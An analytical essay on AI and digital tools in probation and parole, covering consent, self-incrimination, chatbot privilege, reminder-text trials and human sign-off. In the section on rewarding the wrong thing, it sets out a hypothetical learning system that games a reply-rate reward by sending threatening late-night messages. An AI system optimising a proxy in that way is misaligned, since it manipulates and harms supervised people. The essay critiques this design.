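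People without a suitable phone need another option. In *Carefully and humanely progressing responsible and ethical digitisation in probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate in England and Wales, Knight (2025) sees an urgent need for concrete rules to protect people as justice services go digital. Knight's summary of the paper lists digital exclusion among the risks. An agency that puts a man on an ankle tag because he can't afford a smartphone is punishing him for being poor, and lending him a phone would be fairer and cheaper.

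### Agreeing under threat of custody

Owens and colleagues note that some federal appeals courts have held that people who accept search conditions under supervision to stay out of prison give up their right to object under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But these people accepted the court's conditions, and the vendor can change its privacy policy later.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about ordinary customers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company argued a user had consented to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties. That user could have closed her account, but someone on probation or parole may be jailed for doing the same.

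A man who picks a monitoring app over a cell has made a choice, but he has shown only that he prefers the app to prison. He hasn't shown that he accepts seven years of storage, or a chat that his officer can read. Defenders of monitoring can reply that he is better off with the app, but that is true only if he would otherwise be in custody. If a judge would have released him anyway, the app is an extra burden. The law professor Kate Weisburd, whom Owens and colleagues quote, has found no empirical evidence that courts use monitoring as an alternative to prison.

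The preamble to the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in criminal justice states that someone under a legal obligation has no genuine and free choice, so consent alone can't justify processing their data. Countries can still pass laws that let people agree to electronic tags. Britain wrote the directive into its Data Protection Act 2018, and its agencies normally rely on their legal powers instead of consent. The Council of Europe (2024) has drafted a recommendation for prison and probation services, based on its human rights and data protection conventions.

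Consent would mean more if people could refuse without penalty or extra inconvenience. An agency could offer a phone call or appointment that takes about as much effort as the app, so nobody has to choose between a ten-second check-in and a two-hour bus trip. It could let people stop using a chatbot without recording this as non-compliance, and ask for their consent only after a court has settled their release. It could also publish how many people refuse and whether officers treat them more harshly afterwards. If nobody refuses, the alternative is probably worse than it appears.

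Some conditions, such as a GPS tag that protects a former partner, have no equal alternative. A court can still order one, but it should justify the order by the danger to her, not by the man's signed consent.

### Admissions to an officer or an app

The leading American case on confessions under supervision began with a disclosure to a counsellor, whose role a chatbot might now fill. Marshall Murphy was on probation in Minnesota, on terms that required him to attend treatment and be truthful with his probation officer. He told a counsellor that he had committed a rape and murder in 1974. The counsellor told the officer, who asked Murphy about it. He admitted the crimes to her, and she told the police. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

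In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that prosecutors could use Murphy's confession to his probation officer. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but Murphy had to claim that protection and hadn't done so. In the majority's view, his general duty to be truthful did not stop him from refusing to answer. The officer also didn't need to warn him of his right to silence, because Murphy wasn't in custody.

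The court made an exception for threats. If the state says or implies that claiming the right will get someone's probation revoked, his answers count as compelled and prosecutors can't use them at a criminal trial. An app could create such a threat by accident. If it asks "Have you hurt anyone this week?" and logs a blank as a violation, a person on probation has some reason to think that silence will send him to jail. A court might still find this threat too indirect, since Murphy lost partly because nobody had told him that silence would lead to revocation.

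The right also has limits that matter more from day to day. It covers only answers that could support a new criminal charge, so he can't refuse a question just because the answer would reveal a technical violation. If he tells the chatbot he has been drinking, his officer can use that to seek revocation. A prosecutor could later offer "I am going to hurt him" as evidence of intent, even though it isn't an admission of a past crime.

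In Britain, too, the protection against self-incrimination is strongest at a criminal trial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that the UK had denied the businessman Ernest Saunders a fair trial, because prosecutors used answers that the law had forced him to give to inspectors. But recall to prison doesn't require a trial, and the prison and probation service could recall a man on licence partly because of a chat message if it thought he had become more dangerous.

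### Whether a chat is privileged

Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work on his defence without his lawyers asking him to. FBI agents seized about 31 documents of these chats from his home. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither the protection for lawyers' preparatory work nor lawyer-client privilege, which can keep a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court, covered the documents.

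Mondaq's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* (2026) summarises the judge's reasons. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner did not make the chats privileged by sending the results to his lawyers afterwards. He also gave up the privilege over what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude. The chats weren't confidential either. National Law Review's *Claude Is Not an Attorney* (2026) explains that Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

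The law isn't settled. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected ChatGPT material that a woman had produced while preparing her civil case without a lawyer. That ruling won't help someone who tells a probation chatbot about his week. Federal courts have recognised a privilege for conversations with licensed psychotherapists since 1996, but a chatbot has no licence, and Rakoff's reasoning about lawyers would probably apply to this privilege too.

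A separate, closed system could keep a probationer's messages from outsiders while his officer reads all of them. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* points out that Rakoff did not rule on business versions that use chats only for the customer's benefit, but the customer of a probation chatbot is the agency. Until a court decides otherwise, a probationer would be unwise to tell the chatbot what his lawyer has said about a pending revocation.

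Private chatbot use may also come under review. In *AI in Treatment Courts*, MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, writes about courts that supervise people through treatment for problems such as addiction. He wants the team that reviews each case to discuss any use of AI chatbots and record it in the treatment plan, because someone suicidal may rely on a chatbot instead of a therapist. But participants who expect this discussion have a reason not to mention their chatbot use.

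### "I am going to hurt him" under three designs

The man's message could be about a neighbour he plans to attack tonight or a brother who has borrowed his car again. What happens next depends on what the agency has told the chatbot's vendor to pass on.

If the chatbot reports everything, the man's officer receives the message at once. A neighbour in real danger may get a warning, if somebody is on duty. But the man could also be arrested over a remark about his brother. Other people on probation, including the few who are dangerous, will hear about it and type "fine" from then on.

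If the chatbot reports only imminent danger, it needs more information first, because the message contains no name, time or weapon. If he explains that he is just fed up with his brother, nothing leaves the chat. If he says he is outside the neighbour's door, a trained worker takes over and can send the police. He is safer than under full reporting, but both he and the neighbour depend on the software identifying imminent danger correctly. It might miss an attack he plans for next week. He also needs to know the rule beforehand, and some people will stop typing once they know it.

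If the chatbot reports nothing, the man has the least reason to hide anything from it, and the conversation may calm him down. But the neighbour's safety then depends entirely on whether it does, and the man may get a long sentence for an attack that someone could have stopped. The agency may also be unable to keep its promise of confidentiality, because a prosecutor can demand stored chats and the model's supplier may call the police itself. To make that promise honestly, the agency would have to keep the chats on the phone or have them deleted at once, and bar the supplier from reviewing them.

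To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 100 people think about hurting someone and 10 of them would do it. Suppose also that the filter for imminent danger correctly reports 80% of the real dangers people disclose and wrongly reports 10% of the other disclosures.

| What the chatbot reports | People who disclose | Real dangers reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 2 | 18 |
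| Imminent danger | 50 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Let a be the share of people who speak openly when the chatbot reports everything, b the share who do so when it reports only imminent danger, and s the share of disclosed dangers that the filter recognises. The narrower rule produces more real warnings if

b × s > a

If a is 20% and s is 80%, b must be above 25%. This assumes that dangerous people are as open as everyone else, which may be too optimistic.

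Some evidence suggests that confidentiality matters this much. After a 1976 California ruling, *Tarasoff*, many American states required therapists to act when a patient threatened someone. In a 2014 study comparing states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or said less. This is one study, and the states may have differed in other ways. The laws he studied resemble the rule of reporting only imminent danger, so even that rule may make people less candid.

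It still looks like the best of the three for most agencies, because the neighbour may be warned without the chatbot reporting every angry remark. But the report must leave out technical violations. If the officer also learns from it that the man has been drinking and missed his curfew, people will assume the chatbot reports everything.

### Two questions for a supervision chatbot

In *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, an October 2026 brief from the Center for Justice Innovation, Adler proposes standards for the agencies that buy chatbots, the vendors that build them and the clinicians who already do this work. He is mainly concerned with whether users can question what a chatbot tells them and whether they know who else is listening, and less with whether it can understand them as well as a person can.

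The first question matters in supervision because bad advice can lead to a violation. Suppose the chatbot tells the man he may visit a street that his conditions bar. To challenge that answer, he needs to see his conditions and reach a human who can correct it. He also needs a copy of the chat to prove what the chatbot told him.

Before the first message, a supervision chatbot should state, in a language the person reads well, who can read the chat, what it will report and when the vendor deletes the rest. It should repeat this whenever the rules change. A link to a privacy policy isn't enough. In a survey that TechRadar cites, as many as 75% of respondents didn't know that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations, although the survey came from DuckDuckGo, which promotes its products as private.

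Both are good questions, but they check whether the agency is honest more than whether the person consents. Someone under supervision can know exactly who reads his messages and still be unable to refuse, so agencies should also have to show that he can stop using the chatbot without a penalty. Otherwise a chatbot that reports everything could pass if the agency said so clearly.

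## Automated reminders, warnings and rewards

People don't have to disclose anything private to receive a text reminder the evening before a court date, so reminders avoid most of the problems of a chatbot that reports to an officer. There is also better evidence for them than for any other automated intervention in community supervision. Vendors now sell software that goes much further, setting people goals and paying them for good behaviour, but the trials of plain reminders are weak evidence that these added features work.

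### Which of them are nudges

Agencies and vendors send four kinds of automated message. A reminder gives someone the date, time and place of an appointment. A warning alerts them when they are near a place that is risky for them or forbidden by their conditions. A motivational message encourages them, for instance by pointing out that they have kept every appointment this month. A reward gives them something of value, such as a shopping voucher, for behaviour the programme is designed to encourage.

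Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge" in 2008, say a nudge should be easy to avoid and leave people's incentives much as they were. Reminders and motivational messages usually fit that description, but rewards don't, because they work by changing incentives. Some warnings are nudges and others aren't. If a man trying to stay sober gets a message outside his old bar, the message is a nudge if nothing happens when he ignores it, but it gives notice of a penalty if the software also records a violation when he walks in.

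A court reminder that mentions arrest is a borderline case. The judge could issue a warrant whether or not the text arrived, so the text doesn't change the penalty, but it may work because people fear that penalty.

### Texts about court dates

In New York City in 2015, about 40% of people with a court date for a minor offence, such as drinking in public, missed it and could then be arrested. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested whether many of them had simply lost track of the date.

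The city's summons form listed the defendant's height, weight and hair colour above the court date, and warned only on the back that missing court could lead to an arrest warrant. The researchers helped the city move the date and place to the top and put the warning in bold on the front. They then compared the last people to get an old form from each police officer with the first to get a new one. Missed court dates fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%. Nobody assigned the forms at random, but officers switched when their old pad ran out or a supervisor handed them a new one, so the timing had little to do with whom they stopped next.

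A randomised trial tested the text messages. About 11% of defendants, or 23,243 people, had given the officer a mobile number. The control group received no texts, and everyone else received three, at seven days, three days and one day before court. Without texts, 37.9% missed their court date. Messages that encouraged people to make a plan, for instance by setting an alarm, cut this by 6 percentage points. Messages that mentioned arrest cut it by 8.9 points, and a mixture of the two cut it by 9.9. These results apply to people willing to give the police a phone number, who were already slightly more likely to turn up.

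Missing a court date matters mainly because it can lead to a warrant and jail. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues measured both outcomes in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get reminders or not. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of the people without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. By the end of the study, 6.6% of the people without reminders had gone to jail over a missed date, compared with 5.2% of those with them.

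That difference of 1.4 points means one person avoids jail for about every 71 who get texts, although the data are compatible with anything from 38 to 500. Few criminal justice interventions are as cheap as these texts, which cost roughly 60 cents per defendant per case, or about $43 for each person kept out of jail, not counting setup costs.

Other trials have been less encouraging. In rural Shasta County, California, texts cut missed court dates among 1,096 people with housing by 5.3 percentage points, from 49.5%, according to *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list the same result as a 6-point fall that was not statistically significant, so J-PAL is too confident in presenting it as a clear success. The texts made no difference among 363 homeless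 people. Only 35% of those meant to get a text received one, and even they did not attend significantly more often.

An English trial with 946 defendants found slightly more warrants among people assigned to get texts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Police there had often recorded the wrong phone numbers. *This Nudge Was Not Enough*, a trial with 811 victims and witnesses in Staffordshire, found no clear improvement from texts sent two or three days before court.

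| Trial | People | Outcome without texts | Difference with texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2016–17 | 23,243 | 37.9% missed court | 8 points lower on average |
| Mid-sized American city, 2018–19 | 30,870 | 21% missed court | 8.2 points lower |
| American pretrial cases, published 2018 | 10,228 | 13% missed court | 2 points lower, not significant |
| Santa Clara County, 2022–23 | 5,709 | 12.1% got a warrant | 2.5 points lower |
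| Shasta County, people with housing, 2021 | 1,096 | 49.5% missed court | 5–6 points lower, not significant |
| Shasta County, homeless people, 2021 | 363 | Not comparable | No effect |
| England, 2017 | 946 | 22.5% got a warrant | 1.8 points higher, not significant |

*Sources: Fishbane and colleagues; Chohlas-Wood and colleagues; J-PAL.*

Reminders help when they reach people whose only obstacle was forgetting or misunderstanding. They don't provide defendants with childcare or bus fare, and a court with poor phone records may see no benefit from them.

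### Appointment texts in Arkansas

The main trial with people on probation and parole took place in Arkansas in 2018 and 2019. *Arkansas Community Corrections Texting Protocol*, an entry on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating programmes, rates the scheme "Promising". The trial compared 865 people who got no texts with three groups of similar size. One group got a text two days before each appointment, another got one the day before, and the third got texts both four days and one day before. The two-day text had no significant effect, but the other two schedules each had a significant effect.

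The apparent size of the effect depends on the figure quoted. Reason, an American magazine, reports that people missed a little over 7% of appointments without texts and a little over 4% with two, a relative fall of about 43%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite the trial as showing a fall of over 40%. A single text the day before reduced missed appointments by 29%. In absolute terms, two texts prevented about one missed appointment for every eight people over six months.

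The agency had said that people missed about 30% of appointments before the trial, but that figure, much higher than 7%, probably includes cancellations, which made up about 20% of appointments in the control group. The single text reduced cancellations by about 4 points, more than it reduced missed appointments. Fewer cancellations save officers time, but someone who rings to rearrange is much less likely to face a violation than someone who never turns up. CrimeSolutions also credits the two-text schedule with significantly fewer cancellations, but the researchers' own comparison found a clear difference only for the single text.

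Marquis Software, which supplied the texting system, also carried out the random assignment, extracted the attendance records and helped pay some of the researchers. Academics outside the company did the analysis, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the data, but a trial run by an independent team would be more convincing. The researchers also did not measure whether fewer people went back to prison. It is reasonable to expect that fewer would, but officers differ in how they treat a missed appointment, and people who attend more often give officers more chances to notice other violations.

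### Simple texts and AI messages

Every message in these trials was simple enough for a lawyer to check before it went out. In Santa Clara, the software adapted its reminders only to whether the person had confirmed. The first reminder gave their name and the time and place of the hearing, and asked them to reply YES. If they hadn't confirmed by the day before, the software sent a firmer version that mentioned a possible warrant and gave their lawyer's number.

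The trials therefore support sending people accurate practical information, but not letting a model write the texts or choose the tone for each person. Errors in generated messages could undo some of the benefit. If a language model got the courtroom or the time wrong in 0.5% of texts, and each mistake caused a missed hearing, those errors would cancel a fifth of the 2.5-point improvement in Santa Clara.

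Engagement figures are also easy to misread. Among people who got reminders in Santa Clara, 2.9% of those who confirmed received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't. People who already intend to go are more likely to confirm, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that their study wasn't designed to separate this from any effect of confirming itself. A vendor could still present the figures as proof that getting people to reply keeps them out of trouble.

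They also compared a short message with a longer one from the public defender's office. Warrant rates were 12.3% and 13.4%, which is not a significant difference. Wording may still matter, as the New York results suggest, but finding the best wording for each kind of person would take much more data.

### Choosing the moment

A court reminder can be scheduled by date, but a message about drinking or anger has to arrive when it is useful. A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses current data to choose when to send support and which kind. Its designers have to specify when the software checks whether to act (the decision points), the data it uses, the options it can choose from, and the rule for selecting an option based on the data.

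For a man who wants to stay sober, the decision points could be 8 am, 6 pm, and any time his phone comes within 200 metres of a bar he has listed. The data could be his location, his latest craving score out of ten, and the number of messages he has had that day. The options could be a breathing exercise, a suggestion to ring a friend, or nothing. The rule could be to suggest ringing a friend if he is near a listed bar and his craving is 7 or higher, to suggest the exercise if only one of these is true, and to send nothing after two messages in a day.

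The list should include sending nothing, because people get tired of prompts. In 2019, Klasnja and colleagues reported a six-week test of HeartSteps, an app that suggested short walks. Many times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion. The suggestions increased walking at first, but the effect faded over the course of the test.

That design, a micro-randomised trial, suits this kind of programme. With three decision points a day, 50 people would provide 9,000 comparisons in 60 days. Researchers could learn whether a message reduced craving over the next two hours, and whether it worked better in the evening. They would still need an ordinary trial to learn whether the programme as a whole reduced arrests.

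### Location warnings in A-CHESS

The alcohol-recovery app A-CHESS sent location warnings years before the National Institute of Justice proposed them for people on parole. It offers a discussion board, reminders of a person's reasons for not drinking, a weekly check-in and a panic button. It can also warn users when they approach a place they have marked as risky, such as a bar where they used to drink (*Couple-Focused Smartphone Intervention to Reduce Problem Drinking*, 2024).

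David Gustafson and colleagues published the main trial of A-CHESS in 2014. It included 349 people leaving residential treatment for alcohol dependence. The researchers gave 170 of them a phone with the app for eight months in addition to usual care, while the other 179 received usual care alone. They defined a risky drinking day as one when a man had more than four drinks within two hours, or a woman more than three. Over the eight months and four more months of follow-up, people with the app reported an average of 1.39 risky drinking days in the previous 30, compared with 2.75 in the other group.

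Halving risky drinking is an impressive result, even though it relies on self-reports. But the trial tested the whole app, so the location warnings may have contributed a lot or nothing. The control group got neither the app nor a phone, so some of the benefit may have come from easier contact with friends and services.

Later research has continued to use the app but hasn't settled this. A 2018 trial protocol, *Effects of automated smartphone mobile recovery support and telephone continuing care*, compares A-CHESS, telephone counselling, both together and usual care, so the trial can't measure the effect of the warnings alone. A 2021 protocol, *Prospective Prediction of Lapses in Opioid Use Disorder*, goes beyond fixed rules by using location data, text messages and phone logs to predict lapses among people with opioid addiction. By 2021, more than 7,000 people had used the app.

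Most of these users wanted help, which seems to affect whether people benefit. *Use of Digital Health and Digital Therapeutics to Treat SUD*, a 2023 review of addiction treatment in criminal justice, discusses a study of an app for people with a substance use disorder, some of whom were also in trouble with the law. Those who sought help themselves were more likely to benefit than those referred by a justice agency. Clients in trouble with the law preferred their time with a social worker to the app's other services.

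The meaning of a warning also depends on who chose the places. In A-CHESS, a man decides that a particular bar is bad for him, and the phone reminds him of that decision. Purdue's app for Indiana warned people who approached areas that were off limits to them. Such a warning can still help someone who hadn't noticed where he was, but an agency can't expect it to work as well as A-CHESS, whose users had picked the places and could ignore the message without consequences.

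### Software that learns which message to send

The rule in a just-in-time programme can be fixed, or the software can revise it from experience. In the simplest learning version, the software records a person's situation, x, and estimates how good the result will be for each possible message, a. It then sends the message with the highest expected reward:

best message = the a that maximises E(r | x, a)

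Here r is the reward, a number that the developers assign to each outcome. If they set it at 1 for a kept appointment and 0 for a missed one, the expected reward is simply the chance that the person attends. Suppose the software has these invented estimates:

| Situation | Plain reminder | Reminder with bus times | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a car | 88% | 87% | 80% |
| Lives two bus rides away | 70% | 79% | 62% |

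It would send the plain reminder to the driver and the bus times to the other person. For perhaps one message in twenty, it would pick at random instead. Without this exploration, a message that did badly in its first few uses through bad luck might never be tried again.

The method is sound, but it needs more data than the word "personalised" suggests. The software would need about 360 appointments with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 79% with a standard test, and about 17,000 to detect the difference between 88% and 87%. Someone on the lowest level of supervision in Arkansas has only four appointments a year, so no system could learn what works for him from his own record. It has to pool data from hundreds of people and send him the message that worked for others who resemble him on a few measures.

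App replies provide data much faster than appointments do. A person might get three messages a day and answer within minutes, so the software could collect more replies in a week than the person would have appointments in several years. This makes it tempting for developers to optimize for replies, whether or not replying has anything to do with staying out of prison.

### Paying people to comply

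Rewards have a longer history in addiction treatment. Contingency management gives people a reward promptly after a specified behaviour, such as testing negative for drugs. Clinics often raise the reward with each success and reset it after a failure. The US health department, HHS, sees "tremendous potential" in the approach for reducing overdose deaths, particularly those involving stimulants. It recommends vouchers for useful goods and services rather than cash.

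Automating rewards makes them prompt, but it also makes record-keeping errors expensive for participants. Suppose a programme pays $2 for the first treatment session and $1 more for each one after that, but resets to $2 after a missed session. Someone who attends all 12 sessions earns $90. If the clinic forgets to record the eighth, he earns $49. Losing $41 despite full attendance is unlikely to convince him that effort is rewarded.

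Green and Rigano's 2020 plan for reentry phones included bonuses for reaching goals. PARCA, an American app that turns case plans into daily goals, is the clearest attempt to use AI to manage such rewards. A press release from its vendor, Q2i, *Exploring AI-Driven Approaches to Modernizing Probation and Parole in APPA's Perspectives* (2026), describes an "AI-managed digital incentive engine" that rewards treatment attendance, completed goals, progress at work and regular check-ins. It does not explain whether the software learns which rewards to offer or follows fixed rules, or how much the rewards are worth.

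Public money funds the research behind PARCA. The US National Institutes of Health awarded $791,479 to Q2i, a private company, in 2024, according to the grant record, which lists the criminologist Faye Taxman as lead investigator. Such grants commonly go to small companies, and Taxman has studied probation for decades. But she praises the product in the vendor's press releases while leading the study that will be used to evaluate it, so outside researchers should check the results.

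According to the trial registration, which the software company Veeva republishes, the study randomly assigns only 50 participants to PARCA or standard supervision. If the groups were equal in size and 60% of people attended treatment under standard supervision, PARCA would need to raise attendance to about 92% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The grant record describes randomising officers in clusters, which would make the estimate even less precise. The study's overview emphasises surveys and interviews, so the study may be better at showing how much people like the app than whether it keeps them out of prison.

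Travis County, Texas, already uses PARCA in domestic violence cases, while the registration specifies participants who report drug use. In the vendor's press release on EIN Presswire, Taxman says that agencies using the app can reduce reoffending, but no published trial has yet shown this. In domestic violence cases, the most important question is whether former partners are safer, and a man can earn every reward for attendance while still threatening his former partner.

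### Rewarding the wrong thing

It is reasonable to encourage regular check-ins but dangerous to maximise them. Suppose a vendor builds a learning system whose reward is 1 if a person replies within ten minutes and 0 otherwise. Its message library includes some friendly encouragement and a few stern messages written for people who had stopped responding. The software can send any of them at any hour.

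Of the people sent the encouragement at 6 pm, 45% answer promptly, compared with 80% of those sent a message at 11.30 pm saying that their officer can see they haven't responded. The second group are asleep or nearly asleep when the message arrives, and they reply because they are afraid of going to prison. The software doesn't take this fear into account. It sends more of the late messages because its estimates now favour them, although nobody at the company decided to frighten people at night.

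After three months, the results might look like this invented comparison:

| Measure | Encouragement at 6 pm | Stern message at 11.30 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt replies | 45% | 80% |
| Average sleep | 7 hours | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| Work shifts missed per month | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Would tell their officer about a relapse | 50% | 25% |
| Appointments missed | 10% | 14% |

If the vendor's dashboard shows only replies, the system will look very successful. An officer may conclude that people who lost their jobs did so despite excellent support. In Georgia's risk model, having a job lowered the estimated risk for men on probation, so a system that contributes to job losses could make people look more dangerous even as its reply rate rises.

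The agency should check the message log first. A chart of messages by hour would show the drift towards midnight, and a count of messages that mention officers or prison would show the change in tone. The agency should also read people's replies, because a rise in one-word answers suggests that they are responding to be left alone. Measuring sleep requires a wristband or a short survey, and measuring work requires records of shifts or wages. Trust is harder to measure because people who fear their officer won't tell that officer so, and someone outside the agency has to run an anonymous survey.

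These measures are of little use without a comparison group. The agency should randomly choose some people to keep getting fixed daytime reminders, and compare the two groups on missed appointments, jobs and revocations. Without that comparison, the agency can always blame poor results on the people it supervises.

Adding a penalty for late messages may not solve the problem. If the developers subtract 0.2 from the reward after 9 pm, the stern message still scores higher than the encouraging one, at 0.6 to 0.45. Banning messages at night, except in real emergencies, and removing threats from the library both work better. Choosing a better target helps but isn't enough. In New York, messages that mentioned arrest reduced missed court dates more than those that only encouraged planning, so a system that learned from attendance alone might also end up selecting threats.

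### Unseen steering and manipulation

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave the name "hypernudge" to steering people's behaviour with constantly updated data about each person and how they respond. Anyone can inspect and criticise an ordinary nudge, such as a redesigned court form, but a hypernudge may differ for each person and change within a week. A man who gets a frightening message at night doesn't know that his neighbour got a friendly one in the afternoon, and his lawyer can't easily find out.

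In a related argument from 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. By that standard, a court reminder isn't manipulative, because it gives people a fact they can use as they like. The late-night message probably is, because it works by reaching people when they are tired and frightened, and they don't know that the software picked the hour for that reason. Whether the developers intended this makes little difference to the people who receive it.

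This worry becomes more serious as software becomes more capable. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Defenders of nudging reply that there is no neutral alternative, because every form has to put something at the top. Sunstein has long argued that officials can't avoid influencing choices and so might as well do it helpfully. For example, nobody designed the old New York summons to make people miss court, but the court date was hard to find on it, and tens of thousands of people faced arrest.

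This is a good reply for forms and reminders. It is much less convincing for a learning system, since an agency can decide not to have one. Every message has some tone, but that doesn't oblige anyone to adjust the tone to each person's fears.

Defenders also point out that nudges can still work after people are told about them. In a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in forms about their end-of-life medical care, with some options already selected. The default still influenced their choices after the researchers disclosed it. So an agency would often lose little by being open about its nudges. If a message stops working once people know why they got it, that is a good reason not to send it.

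### Advice from people who can jail you

Openness doesn't prevent coercion. Suppose the court has set a man's curfew at 11 pm, and at 9 pm he gets a message from his supervision app suggesting that he head home. He may legally stay out for another two hours, but he'll probably go home because he knows that the agency can see his location and that his officer can ask a judge to send him to prison. If this happens every night, the agency has in effect moved his curfew to 9 pm without asking the court.

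The usual defence of nudges, that people can ignore them, works only if ignoring them is safe. The agency could promise not to record ignored suggestions, but people who have had bad experiences with officials may not believe it. Consent to phone apps likewise depends on what happens to people who refuse.

Only 107 of the 2,898 people assigned to get reminders in Santa Clara opted out, 57 of them because the texts had gone to the wrong number. This suggests people found the messages useful, or at least harmless. It helped that the texts came from the public defender, whose job is to keep clients out of jail. People might find it harder to opt out of messages from an officer, so a low opt-out rate for those messages would be weaker evidence that they approved.

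### Experiments on people who cannot leave

A learning system experiments for as long as it runs, and people under supervision can't easily quit while it experiments on them. Ordinary trials raise the same concern on a smaller scale. If the estimate from Santa Clara is right, reminders would have kept about 39 people in the group that didn't receive them out of jail.

In the researchers' defense, they didn't know this beforehand, since earlier trials had given mixed results. Without a trial, the office might have texted nobody or kept paying for something useless. An agency that changes its messages without measuring the results is also experimenting on people, but it learns nothing from doing so. The trial had an end date, and everyone can now benefit from its findings.

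Continuous learning is harder to defend on those grounds, because the random choices never stop and the software may test messages that no ethics committee has seen. An agency could still allow it within a small library of messages that people have approved and that are harmless enough to send to anybody. The software could then choose between a plain reminder and one with bus times with little further scrutiny, but it should not be allowed to test which threats get the fastest replies.

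### Openness, refusal and the person's own goals

Three limits would exclude most of the bad cases. The person should know that software chose the message and why. He should be able to refuse such messages easily, without anyone holding it against him. And the messages should help him do something he wants to do. How well each kind of intervention meets these limits depends on who runs it:

| Intervention | Open? | Easy to refuse? | Serves the person's own goals? |
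|---|---|---|---|
| Court text from a public defender | Yes | Yes | Usually, since few people want a warrant |
| Warning in A-CHESS | Yes | Yes | Yes, he chose the places |
| Agency's warning near a forbidden street | Yes, if it states the rule | No | Only in part |
| AI-managed rewards | Only if the agency explains how they work | Depends on his conditions | Depends on who sets the goals |
| Learned late-night message | No | No | No |

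Openness is easiest with fixed messages. If the system learns which messages to send, the agency would have to publish the full library of messages and what counts as a reward, and let each person see which facts about them led to a message. These disclosures wouldn't explain every choice, but they would let a defence lawyer notice a pattern, such as all her clients getting threatening messages at midnight.

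The registration describes PARCA as a way for people to set and manage personal goals, whereas Q2i says its AI derives goals from supervision requirements and assessments of a person's risks and needs. These could be the same goals, but a man who wants to see more of his daughter may find that the app focuses mostly on his attendance at group sessions.

An earlier programme let people on probation choose their own early goals and electronic reminders. Spohr, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Client involvement in a web-based intervention targeting substance abuse treatment*, looked at the first 84 people to complete its two online sessions about treatment. The most popular goal, chosen by 62%, was to list things they could do to stay sober, and 52% chose to write down the date and time of their first meeting with their officer. These figures are preliminary and cover only people who finished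 the programme, but they suggest that many people on probation will choose sensible goals if asked.

Sometimes a supervised person's goals are the problem. If a man wants to visit a former partner whom the court has told him to avoid, the agency shouldn't need his agreement to warn him that he is near her street. But a warning sent without his agreement is an order, and the agency should word it as one, tell him what happens if he ignores it, and be ready to defend it in court.

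## What human sign-off adds and what the law requires

When an agency defends an automated order in court, the judge will want to know who decided to give it. Agencies can make sure that a identifiable person did by requiring sign-off, which is a human's approval of a particular action before it takes effect. But sign-off takes staff time, and the evidence on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes is mixed, so an agency has to choose which actions need it.

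### Four ways to involve a human

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual taxonomy puts a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and handling exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). For supervision it helps to split the middle category, because stopping an arrest beforehand is very different from regretting it afterwards. That makes four arrangements:

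- **Approval first:** nothing happens until a human approves the action.
- **Veto:** the action takes effect unless a human stops it within a set time.
- **Review afterwards:** the action takes effect at once, and a human examines the case later.
- **No case review:** humans check samples, totals and complaints, but not each case.

When a reviewer is too busy to read every proposed action in time, requiring her approval delays correct actions, while giving her only a veto lets more wrong ones through. Suppose an officer reads 60% of the proposed actions in time, recognises 70% of the wrong ones she reads, and never blocks a correct one. If she must approve each action first, 18% of the wrong ones take effect (60% × 30%), but 40% of the correct ones are late. If she only has a veto, all the correct ones go ahead on time, but so do 58% of the wrong ones. When nobody is on duty, such as at 11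 pm, a veto stops nothing. A veto therefore suits only actions that do less harm when they are wrong than when they are late.

### Placing five actions

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Does an hour's delay matter? | Helps or punishes? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | A missed appointment | Usually | Rarely | Helps | No case review, with spot checks |
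| Crisis conversation | Distress or bad advice | Partly | Yes | Helps, unless it reports him | Starts at once, with a worker on call and review afterwards |
| Officer alert | Suspicion, perhaps a visit | Mostly, if someone corrects the record | Depends on the alert | Either | Sent at once, with approval before anyone records a violation |
| Tighter curfew | Lost shifts and more ways to break the conditions | Only for the future | Rarely | Punishes | Approval first, by whoever may lawfully change the condition |
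| Arrest request | Jail, perhaps a lost job | No | Sometimes | Punishes | Approval first, with a reviewer on duty at all hours |

None of the four criteria in the table is enough on its own. Jenkins (2026), a former probation chief, describes in *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* how alerts and other system output routinely feed into case notes, violation reports and recommendations to revoke. An agency has to count those later steps when it judges an alert's severity, even though the alert itself is only a message and seems harmless.

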